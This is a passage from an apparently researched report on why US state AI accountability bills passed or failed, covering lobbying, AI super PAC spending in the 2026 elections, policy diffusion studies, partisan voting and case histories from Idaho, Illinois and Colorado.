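Five people or groups, including the state's civil rights commission, supported Hill's bill and three opposed it, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2021). The bill never got past the hearing. The Tech Council may have stopped it, but many bills die in committee without organized opposition.

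### Amendments and governors

Lobbyists often try to change a bill rather than kill it. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* calls this "constructive lobbying", in which the lobbyist offers a legislator information or money and supports the bill in a form that suits the client. Workday, which sells human resources software, endorsed California's 2024 algorithmic accountability bill after legislators removed people's right to sue (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024, *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes*). CalChamber remained opposed because it feared that impact assessments could become public in litigation.

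Opponents can therefore win changes without giving anything in return. According to GovBuddy, the September 2025 amendments to AB 1018 exempted generative AI, reduced how long companies had to keep documents, and listed factors for courts to consider when setting penalties. Opponents kept campaigning against the bill after these concessions.

Sponsors who weaken a bill to satisfy business can also lose supporters. Colorado's AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, opposed the state's 2024 bill because it relied on companies to report their own discrimination. The federation's representative, Kjersten Forseth, said this would give large companies "an extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer".

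Lobbyists can stop a bill that majorities in both chambers support by persuading one person, the governor. CalChamber sent copies of all three AB 13 letters to Governor Newsom's office, the first while the bill was still in its original chamber. A governor can also stop a bill by threatening a veto, as Connecticut's governor did in 2024. Private conversations between lobbyists and governors leave little evidence, so it is hard to tell whether a governor adopted a lobbyist's view or already shared it.

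### What research on lobbying has found

Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, studied Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which record the positions that organizations take on bills. Lobbying, especially in opposition, predicted what happened to a bill. It strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but did not seem to win committee votes. AB 13 fits this pattern well, since it won its votes and then stopped moving.

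*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of lobbying in Washington, DC, found that money mattered less than people tend to assume. Between 1999 and 2002, the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 randomly selected federal issues. They identified 214 "sides", each a set of people and groups that wanted the same outcome, and followed each issue for about four years.

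The researchers then compared each group's success with its resources, such as lobbying expenditure, campaign contributions and the number of former officials it employed. No correlation reached 0.10, the level at which a resource would account for about 1% of the variation in outcomes. One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending existing policy. Lobbyists who wanted change succeeded only about 40% of the time over four years, according to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*.

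The status quo has such an advantage because opponents need to stop a bill at only one stage. Suppose a bill must pass a subject committee, a fiscal committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then get the governor's signature. If it has an 80% chance at each of these seven stages, its overall chance is only 21%. An opponent who cuts the chance at one stage from 80% to 40% halves the overall chance to about 10%.

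These findings do not mean that business has little power. The study covered Congress rather than the states, and existing policy may reflect earlier business victories. Good Authority, a political science website, adds that business groups can afford to pursue many issues at once, while citizens' groups must save their resources for the biggest fights. The AB 13 coalition only needed to keep existing policy in place, and it could probably have done so with far less money than its members had.

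Experiments can test lobbying more directly. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and randomly chose which legislators would receive information about pending bills. In the first of four experiments, an advocate for veterans briefed legislators in person. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group. When a legislative staff member gave the same information, they cosponsored 26.7%. Adjusting for which bills each person covered reduced the staff member's effect to four percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. In the other three experiments, lobbyists emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support, but the information again had no detectable effect.

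This is good evidence that information from a lobbyist seldom wins over an ordinary legislator late in the process. It is much weaker evidence about lobbying to stop a bill, because all three lobbyists were seeking support and the education experiments left out party leaders, who have the most influence over what reaches the floor. One lobbyist insisted on contacting certain leaders, so the researchers could not assign them at random.

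### Why spending and failure can mislead

Comparing bills that lobbyists opposed with bills they ignored can give the wrong answer about lobbying's effect, because lobbyists choose which bills to oppose. Suppose legislators introduce 100 bills, 80 of which have no chance of passing. Lobbyists ignore those and oppose the other 20. Without opposition, 16 of the 20 would pass, but lobbyists stop eight of those 16. Eight of the 20 opposed bills (40%) become law, compared with none of the 80 they ignored. Opposition would seem to help bills pass, even though it halved the number of new laws.

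It is also possible to overestimate the effect of lobbying. A vague or expensive bill attracts opponents, but it also worries legislators who never meet a lobbyist, so it could fail amid heavy lobbying that didn't cause the failure. In Washington State, Senator Bob Hasegawa called "corporate influence" the big obstacle to his bill on government systems. Technology groups opposed the bill, but so did the governor's office and the state's technology agency, and opposition from either industry or government might have been enough to stop it.

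If lobbyists mainly oppose bills that might pass, opposed bills should do better than average, but Butler and Miller found that they did worse. This suggests that lobbyists' opposition had a real effect, although opposed bills may also have been more controversial to begin with.

The best evidence on accountability bills comes from comparing versions of similar proposals. Opposition disappeared when AB 302 left out vendors' assessments, which suggests that vendors' duties had provoked much of it. Business groups still fought AB 1018 after it lost its audits and developers' assessments in 2026. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of lobbying, because the politics of AI also changed between versions.

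### How AI lobbying changed after 2023

All the groups that signed the AB 13 letters were trade associations, and most represented businesses that might use automated systems rather than build them. By 2024 the technology industry was campaigning more publicly. The Consumer Technology Association bought advertisements and built a website urging Connecticut legislators to defeat Senator James Maroney's bill, according to Bedayn and colleagues. Meanwhile, critics accused Maroney of promoting bills the industry had written. AI developers also began taking positions under their own names on frontier bills such as California's SB 1047.

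In 2025 venture capital firms and free-market groups became more prominent. The largest AI companies were lobbying for light national rules that would override state ones, Pluribus News reported, citing Politico. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was among those who urged Congress to block state laws, arguing that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. That total was a poor measure of the burden on companies because it included AI bills of every kind.

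AI companies' spending on state lobbying is harder to track than campaign spending, and nobody seems to have published a reliable national total. Each state has its own disclosure rules, and few legislatures systematically publish which organizations lobbied on which bills. A company can also work through several trade associations that lobby on many other subjects.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

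Much of that spending came from super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI network, got much of its funding from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that such committees aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. A rival network, Public First, supported regulation. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides also spent on state elections.

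The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) covers the figures more fully. The networks spent $21.3 million of the total, or 42%, supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's frontier AI bill as a state legislator. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. He said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

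Both networks spent on the race and Bores might have lost anyway, so his defeat does not prove that the money beat him. His bill was already law by then. His defeat may have a larger effect on other legislators who are considering similar bills. California legislators let AB 1018 die two months after Bores lost, but there is no evidence that his defeat influenced them.

The AI super PACs were more cautious in the general election. When Sledge published the analysis in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

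The November results were poor for the AI industry. Its biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which opposes the industry and had an incentive to emphasize its losses, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) covers AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together, which spent a combined $250 million. Their candidates won all the safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

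A committee's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because backing safe candidates raises the rate without changing who gets elected. Its money may also have narrowed the margin in close races it lost. Nearly all of these figures concern Congress, which can override state laws but does not vote on state bills. The spending also came too late to explain why most accountability bills failed.

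## Did states copy one another?

Legislators often reused each other's AI bills, but there is little evidence that one state's AI law made other states more likely to pass one. The main statistical study of early AI laws found no clear sign that neighboring states influenced each other, though it covered too few laws to rule it out. Laws on consumer privacy and self-driving cars spread much further. Sponsors of bills on automated decisions had plenty of text to copy but no version that most businesses would accept.

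### Four ways a policy spreads

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choice affects another's. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four mechanisms and tests them on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

| Mechanism | Why a government follows another | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | It thinks the policy worked elsewhere | Share of the state's population in cities with the restriction |
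| Economic competition | It wants to gain business or avoid losing it | Population of nearby cities without the restriction, divided by the city's own |
| Imitation | It wants to resemble a leader | Whether the nearest larger city had the restriction |
| Coercion | A higher government pressures or overrules it | Whether the state had its own law, and whether that law barred local ones |

They found evidence for all four. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and larger cities were better at learning and less worried about losing business to their neighbors.

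Legislators can adopt the same law through learning or imitation. Those who learn look at what the law did elsewhere, while those who imitate mainly want their government to resemble one they admire. Competition can speed up or slow down a policy's adoption. A town that bans smoking in restaurants may lose customers to a neighbor that allows it, so it has a reason to wait until the neighbor acts. Suppose a small town is next to a city with five times as many people, and neither has a ban. The town scores 5 on Shipan and Volden's measure of competition and the city scores 0.2, because the town has more to lose.

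Competition between states mostly worked against the broad bills on company decisions. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's partly because he thought it would discourage investment. That fear was only partly justified. Moving to another state usually would not exempt a developer from a bill that covers decisions about the first state's residents. But the developer might still prefer to open its next office in a state with friendlier politicians.

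### How to test for diffusion

Neighboring states may pass similar laws because one influenced the other, or because they have similar voters and economies. Researchers try to separate these explanations with event history analysis, which *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) introduced to the study of state policy. Each observation is one state in one year, and a state leaves the data after it adopts the policy because it can no longer adopt it for the first time.

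A common version of the model is:

$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = a + b_1x_{1,it} + b_2x_{2,it} + \dots + c\,n_{i,t-1}$$

The probability that state $i$ adopts in year $t$, given that it has not yet done so, is $p_{it}$. The fraction on the left is the odds of adopting, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each $x$ is one of the state's own traits, such as its unemployment rate. The last term, $n$, is 1 if a bordering state had adopted by the year before and 0 otherwise. If states follow their neighbors, $c$ should be above zero even after accounting for the states' own traits.

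For AI laws, Parinandi and colleagues estimated a coefficient of −1.04 for unemployment. Because the equation models the log odds of adoption, one more percentage point of unemployment multiplies the odds by $e^{-1.04}$, or about 0.35. A state with a 20% chance of adopting in a given year would have about an 8% chance if its unemployment rate were one point higher and nothing else changed.

### What predicted early AI laws

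Parinandi and colleagues' data cover 181 AI bills from 2018 to August 2022, 27 of which became law. Their main model follows each state until its first AI law and includes 266 state-years and 15 factors. The table shows five of these factors. A trifecta means one party controls the governorship and both legislative chambers.

| Factor | Multiplies the odds of adopting by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
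| One more point of unemployment | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.96 |
| One more point of inflation | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Democratic trifecta | 8.9 | 0.8 to 100 |
| A bordering state has adopted | 2.4 | 0.4 to 15 |
| Professionalism score 0.1 higher | 1.4 | 0.6 to 3.4 |

The ranges follow from the paper's coefficients and standard errors. Where a range includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect at all.

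The researchers suggest that legislators avoid AI policy in hard times because voters associate AI with lost jobs. That is possible, but the pandemic is another possible explanation. Unemployment jumped in 2020, when many legislatures also suspended or shortened their sessions and had less time for new subjects.

The inflation result is weaker than it looks. The model uses the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state, so it cannot explain why one state adopted and another did not. It can only help explain differences between years, and the data cover very few. The model also estimates that each year multiplied the odds of adoption by about 19. With so few years, it is hard to separate the effect of inflation from everything else that changed over time.

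The estimated effect of Democratic trifectas is large but very uncertain. In a separate model of which states introduced AI bills, Democratic control made no detectable difference. Perhaps it helps bills pass more than it encourages legislators to introduce them. Democratic control was clearly not enough to pass accountability bills, since many of them died while California, New York and Washington State all had Democratic trifectas.

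The neighbor results are inconsistent. Having a neighbor with an AI law multiplied the odds by about 2.4 in the first model, but by about 0.8 in a second model that also counts a state's later AI laws. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from no effect. A test of whether states followed others with a similar ideology, even distant ones, also found no clear effect.

The paper's supplement, *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, uses a finer measure of how far a state's AI bills got, from introduction to the governor's approval. Neighboring states again had no clear effect. There is weak evidence that bills tended to get less far in more professional legislatures, which fits the poor record of New York and Massachusetts.

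### What 27 laws can and cannot show

Twenty-seven laws are very few for a model with 15 factors. A common rule of thumb is about ten events per factor, which would mean 150 adoptions. The main model has fewer than two per factor, and it counts only each state's first law. Its results are therefore consistent with a neighbor's law cutting the odds of adoption by more than half or multiplying them by almost 15, so "no significant effect" here means that there is too little data to tell whether neighbors' laws mattered.

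A small number of adoptions can sometimes be enough to detect influence between states. Berry and Berry also had only about 27 adoptions, over 857 state-years between 1964 and 1986, but they found that a state was more likely to start a lottery when more of its neighbors had one. Their problem was easier, with seven factors, one well-defined policy and over 20 years of data. Lotteries also gave states a direct reason to respond to their neighbors, because people could cross the border to buy tickets.

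For AI laws, the definition of adoption is a bigger problem than the number of adoptions. Parinandi and colleagues' model treats a Utah law on research partnerships between universities and companies as the same event as Colorado's rules on insurers' algorithms. It tests whether having a neighbor with any AI law makes a state more likely to pass one of any kind, so a state that closely copied Colorado's insurance law and one that set up an unrelated research program would count equally as followers.

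Sharing a border is also a poor predictor of which states copy each other in this field. The sponsors of Colorado's 2024 law and Connecticut's very similar bill worked together, though their states are some 1,500 miles apart. And the data end in August 2022, before most of the broad bills on company decisions were introduced.

Even with better data, findings about one policy may apply poorly to another. In *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, Connor and Clauset (2018) tested whether traits of the early adopters, such as wealth, ideology and legislative professionalism, predicted which of 170 policies that began in the states would become national. Together with the policy's subject and era, these traits predicted the outcome correctly 57% of the time, compared with 52% for guessing that no policy would become national.

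### How the parties voted

Parinandi and colleagues also examined 32 final-passage roll calls on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Their models cover 3,003 individual votes, 1,710 of them on consumer protection bills. Two people read each bill and classified it as consumer protection if it aimed to protect the public from misuse of AI, prevent illegal discrimination or promote equal opportunity. The other bills mostly concerned economic development.

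In the model, Democrats had a 99.8% chance of voting yes on consumer protection bills, and Republicans had an 84% chance. Conservative legislators were less likely to vote yes even after the model accounted for party, while members of a committee responsible for the bill were more likely to vote yes. On the other bills, Parinandi and colleagues found no clear split by party or ideology.

Most Republicans still voted yes, but these votes come from an unusual set of bills. A bill that reaches final passage has usually attracted broad support already, and the many that died in committee never got a final vote. Of the 18 consumer protection measures in the data, all but one, from Idaho, came from states with Democratic legislatures, so the Republicans voting on them were mostly in the minority. Two of the 18, Washington's SB 5092 and SB 5693, were state budgets, which Republicans had many other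 reasons to oppose.

Votes on AI bills also became more partisan. At first, the parties differed less on AI bills than on the average bill, but by 2022 they differed more. This may be partly because the bills changed. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which covers the same years, describes early bills as largely about government use of AI, and later ones as increasingly about the private sector. A Republican who accepted rules for state agencies could oppose similar rules for businesses without changing their mind.

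### Copied bills that did not become law

A copied bill is evidence that an idea has spread, even if no legislature passes it. The fullest study of copying in this field is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. It covers 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, 1,564 of them in the states and Washington, DC, and the rest in Congress.

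Software that sorted the bills by the words they contained placed 319 in a group on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, the group closest to accountability bills. New York introduced 69 of these. Bills on AI-generated content and on task forces were more common, with over 500 of each.

The researchers then looked for text from three model bills, which are templates that legislators can adapt. One came from Workday, a human resources software company, according to Recorded Future News. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote another, and the third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organization that writes model legislation for state lawmakers.

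The software compared every template sentence of at least ten words with the text of every bill. It scored each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. The researchers called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more.

| Model bill | Published | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
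| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | March 2024, by journalists | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total, closely matched a template. Five of the bills matching the Lawyers' Committee's text were in Congress, and the others were in Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Washington State. Bills resembling Workday's text appeared in California, Illinois, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington State. Bills matching ALEC's template appeared in Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah, where no bill was close to the other two templates. Legislators in Illinois, New York and Washington State introduced bills resembling both the business template and the civil rights one.

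Copying may have been more common than the low total suggests, because the researchers searched only for the text of three templates. Their count misses legislators who copied directly from each other and sponsors who borrowed a template's ideas but reworded them. Journalists had linked Connecticut's SB 2 to Workday's text, for example, but the bill fell below the similarity threshold.

The matches also don't show who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 resembled Workday's template before it was public. Workday may have shared the text privately or taken language from those bills, and Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell which. The Lawyers' Committee released its template in December 2023, and four bills from that year resembled it, so at least some of those bills probably came first.

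Five bills resembled Workday's text in 2024, but only one did in early 2025. Pham and colleagues think press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the drop. A civil rights group would have been wary of a bill it knew an employment software company had promoted, whatever the bill required.

None of the six states with a bill close to Workday's text enacted a broad law on company decisions in those years. Copied bills can pass, as some later did for frontier AI. A template saves a sponsor drafting time and offers developers the prospect of similar rules in several states, but it does not help persuade a fiscal committee or a reluctant governor. Opponents can also reuse their arguments when the next state considers the same text.

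### One draft in two states

The clearest case of deliberate copying is the bill that Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and James Maroney of Connecticut wrote together. Maroney also helped lead a bipartisan working group that the Future of Privacy Forum convened for legislators from dozens of states. Members compared proposals and tried to agree on definitions and duties before introducing bills at home. States also copied some text directly, such as the phrase "substantial factor", which Colorado took from Connecticut.

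Colorado passed SB 24-205 but Connecticut did not pass an identical bill, although Democrats controlled both state governments. The governors are a more likely reason for the difference than the bills' text or the governing party. Jared Polis disliked Colorado's bill but signed it, while Connecticut's governor threatened a veto.

Companies often complain about a patchwork of state rules, and the group's common definitions would have made it cheaper to comply in several states. But that saving depended on several states passing the bill, and a company that disliked the bill's duties had no reason to want the first state to pass it.

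### Did Colorado's troubles put other states off?

Legislators in other states may have concluded from Colorado's experience that a broad law was not worth the trouble. In 2025, while Colorado was still trying to revise its law, broad bills failed in several other states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025) found that legislatures had moved toward "targeted, transparency-focused rules".

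The timing is consistent with Colorado's difficulties discouraging other states, but also with other explanations. California's AB 331 and the District of Columbia's bill had failed before Colorado passed its law. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in 2025, when Colorado's difficulties were already well known, and only the Republican governor's veto stopped it. The 2024 election had also encouraged business opposition nationally. Colorado's problems gave opponents a useful example, but they probably would have fought these bills anyway.

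Shipan and Volden point out that policymakers cannot learn about policies nobody has tried. Other states could see from Colorado how businesses and a governor reacted to a broad law. But because the law never took effect, they could not learn whether impact assessments reduced discrimination or what the assessments cost.

An event history model would not help much here, because a state that studied Colorado's law and decided against a similar one would be coded 0, the same as a state that never considered one. A better test would be to search hearings, amendments and veto messages for references to Colorado, and to interview legislators soon after they decided. Berry and Berry warn against surveying officials years later, when many have left office and the others may not remember accurately. Nobody seems to have done such a study. The replacement law's influence is even harder to judge, because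 Polis signed it in May 2026, after many legislatures had finished for the year.

### How privacy laws spread

Rules on how companies use data can spread widely among states, as consumer privacy laws did. California passed the first comprehensive one in 2018, and by the end of 2024 about 20 states had one, including Republican states such as Texas, Utah and Tennessee. These laws typically let people see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them, and opt out of its sale.

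Most states followed the privacy law that Virginia passed in 2021 rather than California's. Virginia's law drew heavily on a bill that had repeatedly failed in Washington State because legislators there could not agree on whether people should be able to sue. Virginia left enforcement to its attorney general and gave companies 30 days to fix a violation. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, note that technology companies had lobbied states for protection against customers' privacy suits.

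Large companies had reasons to accept these privacy laws. Many already had to follow European privacy law and California's, so a milder state law added little cost. Supporting Virginia's version also made other states less likely to copy California or allow private lawsuits. Companies had no similar reason to support a mild algorithm bill, because no state had a strict algorithm law in force, and employers and landlords were usually better off with no law.

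Business groups opposed Colorado's 2024 law and California's AB 1018, even though both also left enforcement to officials. Both measures would have required companies to examine their decisions for bias and explain them to the people affected, which was much less familiar work than answering requests for data.

Some rules on automated decisions did spread as part of state privacy laws. Virginia's law and many later ones let people opt out of profiling, the automated analysis of their personal data, when companies use it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Rodriguez and Maroney had each sponsored their state's privacy law before they turned to AI, so they had already seen this approach succeed. But Virginia's law, like most others, does not cover people acting as employees or job applicants, and an opt-out is of little use to people who don't know a company is profiling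 them.

### How self-driving car laws spread

Nevada passed the first state law on autonomous vehicles in 2011. Mallinson and colleagues sorted the contents of state laws passed between 2010 and 2023 into six subjects: commercial use, insurance, licensing, operators, testing and the privacy of vehicle data. By 2023, 40 states had a law on at least one of these subjects, but only California covered all six.

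Automated-vehicle laws spread among the states, but their provisions differed. Alabama exempted groups of trucks that drive close together under electronic control from its rule against following too closely. Georgia let people without a driver's license use a fully engaged automated driving system. California required manufacturers to get a permit and carry insurance before testing on public roads. Mallinson and colleagues describe these differences but do not test whether one state's law caused another's.

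Competition between states helps explain why so many acted on self-driving cars. Mallinson and colleagues note that state legislators often point to neighboring states that might otherwise attract people and companies. A company that wants to test a car without a human driver may need a legislature to change rules written for human drivers, so states that want its business have a reason to pass a law. Employers need no such permission to score job applicants, so the same competition gave legislators a reason to avoid new duties on hiring software.

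The vehicle laws follow a similar pattern. Companies wanted legislation in this field, but the rules that restricted them still spread less. Eighteen states authorized testing on public roads, while only five protected the privacy of the data that vehicles collect. Mallinson and colleagues suggest that privacy rules may take more time and expertise to write, or that states had different priorities. Industry interests could also explain the difference, since permission to test helps a manufacturer while a privacy rule limits what it can do with its data.

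## What set apart the bills that passed?

The accountability bills that became law were mostly less demanding than those that failed. They usually dealt with one use of software, required disclosure more often than proof of fairness, and had weak enforcement or none. Many also won votes from both parties. These traits tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. A law that passes because it requires little may not change much. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, had few visible effects in its first two years.

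### Getting a vote, then winning it

Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, analyzed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026, covering all 50 states. The number of bills grew more than 35-fold over that period, and most never reached a floor vote. The researchers used a two-stage hurdle model. It estimates the chance that a bill gets a floor vote and then, only for bills that got one, the chance of becoming law:

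$$P(\text{law}) = P(\text{vote}) \times P(\text{law}\mid\text{vote})$$

Looking separately at whether bills get a floor vote and whether they then pass can reveal effects that the overall pass rate hides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders send 100 AI bills to a technology committee and 100 to a general one. Twenty of the technology committee's bills and 40 of the general committee's get a floor vote, and 16 from each committee become law. Both committees have a 16% pass rate, but the technology committee's bills are half as likely to get a vote (20% against 40%) and twice as likely to pass once they get one (80% against 40%).

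Khan and colleagues found that referral to a specialist committee was "the primary barrier to a floor vote" and that cross-party alignment was decisive for enactment. Their abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much either factor changed a bill's chances.

The meaning of the committee finding is also unclear. Specialist committees may stop more bills because their members examine them more closely, or bills may stall because no committee knows the subject well. In a poster on federal AI bills, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin recommended dedicated AI committees to keep bills from getting stuck, which suggests they see the lack of a suitable committee as the problem, at least in Congress.

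In North Carolina, two committees reported HB 934 favorably in April and May 2025. Legislators never voted it down, but it then went to a third committee, on election law, and was still there when Gaikwad and colleagues wrote about it in 2026.

The abstract does not define cross-party alignment either. Having many sponsors is apparently not enough, because *From Proposals to Enactment*, a study of AI bills in Congress, found that bills with more sponsors made less progress. Cross-party support may also partly reflect how mild a bill is. A bill to set up a task force will probably attract both parties and pass easily, but a few allies in the other party would not necessarily be enough to pass a bill requiring bias audits.

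AI laws in general have come from both Republican and Democratic states. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI bills that governors had signed, 136 of them (62%) from states that Donald Trump won in 2024. Trump won 31 of the 50 states, also 62%.

### What legislators said they wanted

The parties differed more on how to regulate AI than on whether it was risky. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states.

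| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
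| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Nearly all the legislators (96%) wanted AI to be managed carefully, and 65% thought it better to start regulating than to wait. But most Republicans preferred that government monitor companies and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's expertise in AI.

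The parties also disagreed about whom to consult. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. But both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on ethical and social questions.

The researchers also looked for patterns among 91 legislators who answered all 12 main questions. The main pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, separated legislators who emphasized innovation from those who emphasized ethics and regulation. It was not closely related to party.

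About 45% of the legislators surveyed would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no clear difference between the parties. Only data privacy legislation was more popular. Similar requirements later met heavy opposition in California and Colorado. Legislators can easily support a risk assessment in a survey, when nobody has estimated its cost and no employers are writing letters against it.

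The response rate was only about 2%, and nobody from California, New Jersey or Texas took part. The sample had about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is around 18 percentage points or more. The splits on formal regulation, policing and weapons are that large. The smaller gaps could be noise, and apparent agreement could hide a real difference.

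### How Idaho dropped its bias test

Jacobson and colleagues also traced the debates over five AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. To learn what makes an AI bill partisan, they considered how sponsors described the problem, which duties they proposed, who took part and which policy area the bill seemed to belong to.

Idaho's law concerns tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime while on bail. As introduced in February 2019, *House Bill No. 118* (Idaho Legislature, 2019) would have banned these tools until testing showed them to be "free of bias". It would have required a tool to predict successfully at the same rate for protected groups as for everyone else, with balanced error rates.

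That standard may have been impossible to meet. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 defendants in one group would miss court, compared with 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 70% of the people who would miss court and 20% of those who would not, so its error rates are equal. It flags 350 people in the first group, of whom 210 (60%) would miss court, and 300 in the second, of whom 140 (47%) would. The bill did not specify how to measure successful prediction. If the term means the share of flagged people who would miss court, the tool fails, and so would any useful tool that sometimes flags people wrongly, as long as the groups' underlying rates differed. If the term means overall accuracy, the tool does almost equally well for both groups, at 77% and 78%.

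At a committee hearing, the bill's supporters argued that the tools could introduce racial bias, which Representative Hartgen disputed. Mark Manweiler, representing the state's criminal defense attorneys, also opposed the bill. He considered the existing bail system fundamentally unfair and thought the bill would block reform because of "a theoretical potential problem" with algorithms.

The bill's sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then emphasized transparency, as did Jeff Clayton, who had helped draft the bill and ran a trade group of bail insurance companies. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a commercial reason to restrict the tools. Clayton told the committee that transparency mattered most, whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. An ACLU representative described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions,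 which interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. The committee narrowly approved the bill, and Chaney offered to amend it.

| Stage in 2019 | What the bill required | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 8 | Proof that a tool was free of bias, public records on how it was built, no trade secret claims in criminal cases | Narrow committee approval |
| House amendment, February 27 | No proof of freedom from bias, public records, a right to check one's own score, no trade secret claims in criminal or civil cases | House, 66 to 2 |
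| Senate amendment, March 14 | The same main duties, with tighter wording on records and trade secrets | Senate, 33 to 0, then House, 60 to 0 |

Chaney himself moved the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which replaced the whole text. The House vote was nearly unanimous even before the Senate's edits, according to the Idaho Legislature's history of the bill. The final text, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), lacks the bias test but is stronger in another respect, because it gives defendants a new right to review the calculations behind their own scores.

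Groups on the left and right supported Idaho's House Bill 118. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) called the original restrictions reasonable and asked for stronger ones. Haunschild (2019), in *House Bill 118*, rated the bill favorably for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group, because it would increase public access to information.

Chaney had apparently not changed his mind about bias. In MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, he said he would rather get rid of the tools than use biased ones. He hoped openness would let watchdogs find and challenge any bias.

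Dropping the bias test probably helped Idaho's bill, since opponents had objected to the test at the hearing. But California's AB 13 died even after its sponsor made a similar concession, making vendors' assessments voluntary. The industry most involved in Idaho's debate supported the bill, while 27 business groups opposed California's.

### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois also started with disclosure. HB 2557 of 2019 requires employers to tell job candidates if AI will analyze their video interviews, and to get their consent. A House committee approved the bill without debate, and two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered support at a hearing. Members of both parties voted for it. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice alone would do nothing about discrimination and might help employers justify using the software.

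Two years later, HB 53 dealt with discrimination more directly. Employers that rely only on AI to decide whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires. Representative Wheeler, a Republican who defended the bill, called it "dipping our toe in the water". The bill had no enforcement provisions, and an employer could avoid it by giving a person some part in the choice. A small group of Republicans in each chamber still voted against it.

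Illinois later went further. Since January 2026, its human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Its mild first law did not stop the state from adding these stronger duties, though nobody knows whether it made them easier to pass.

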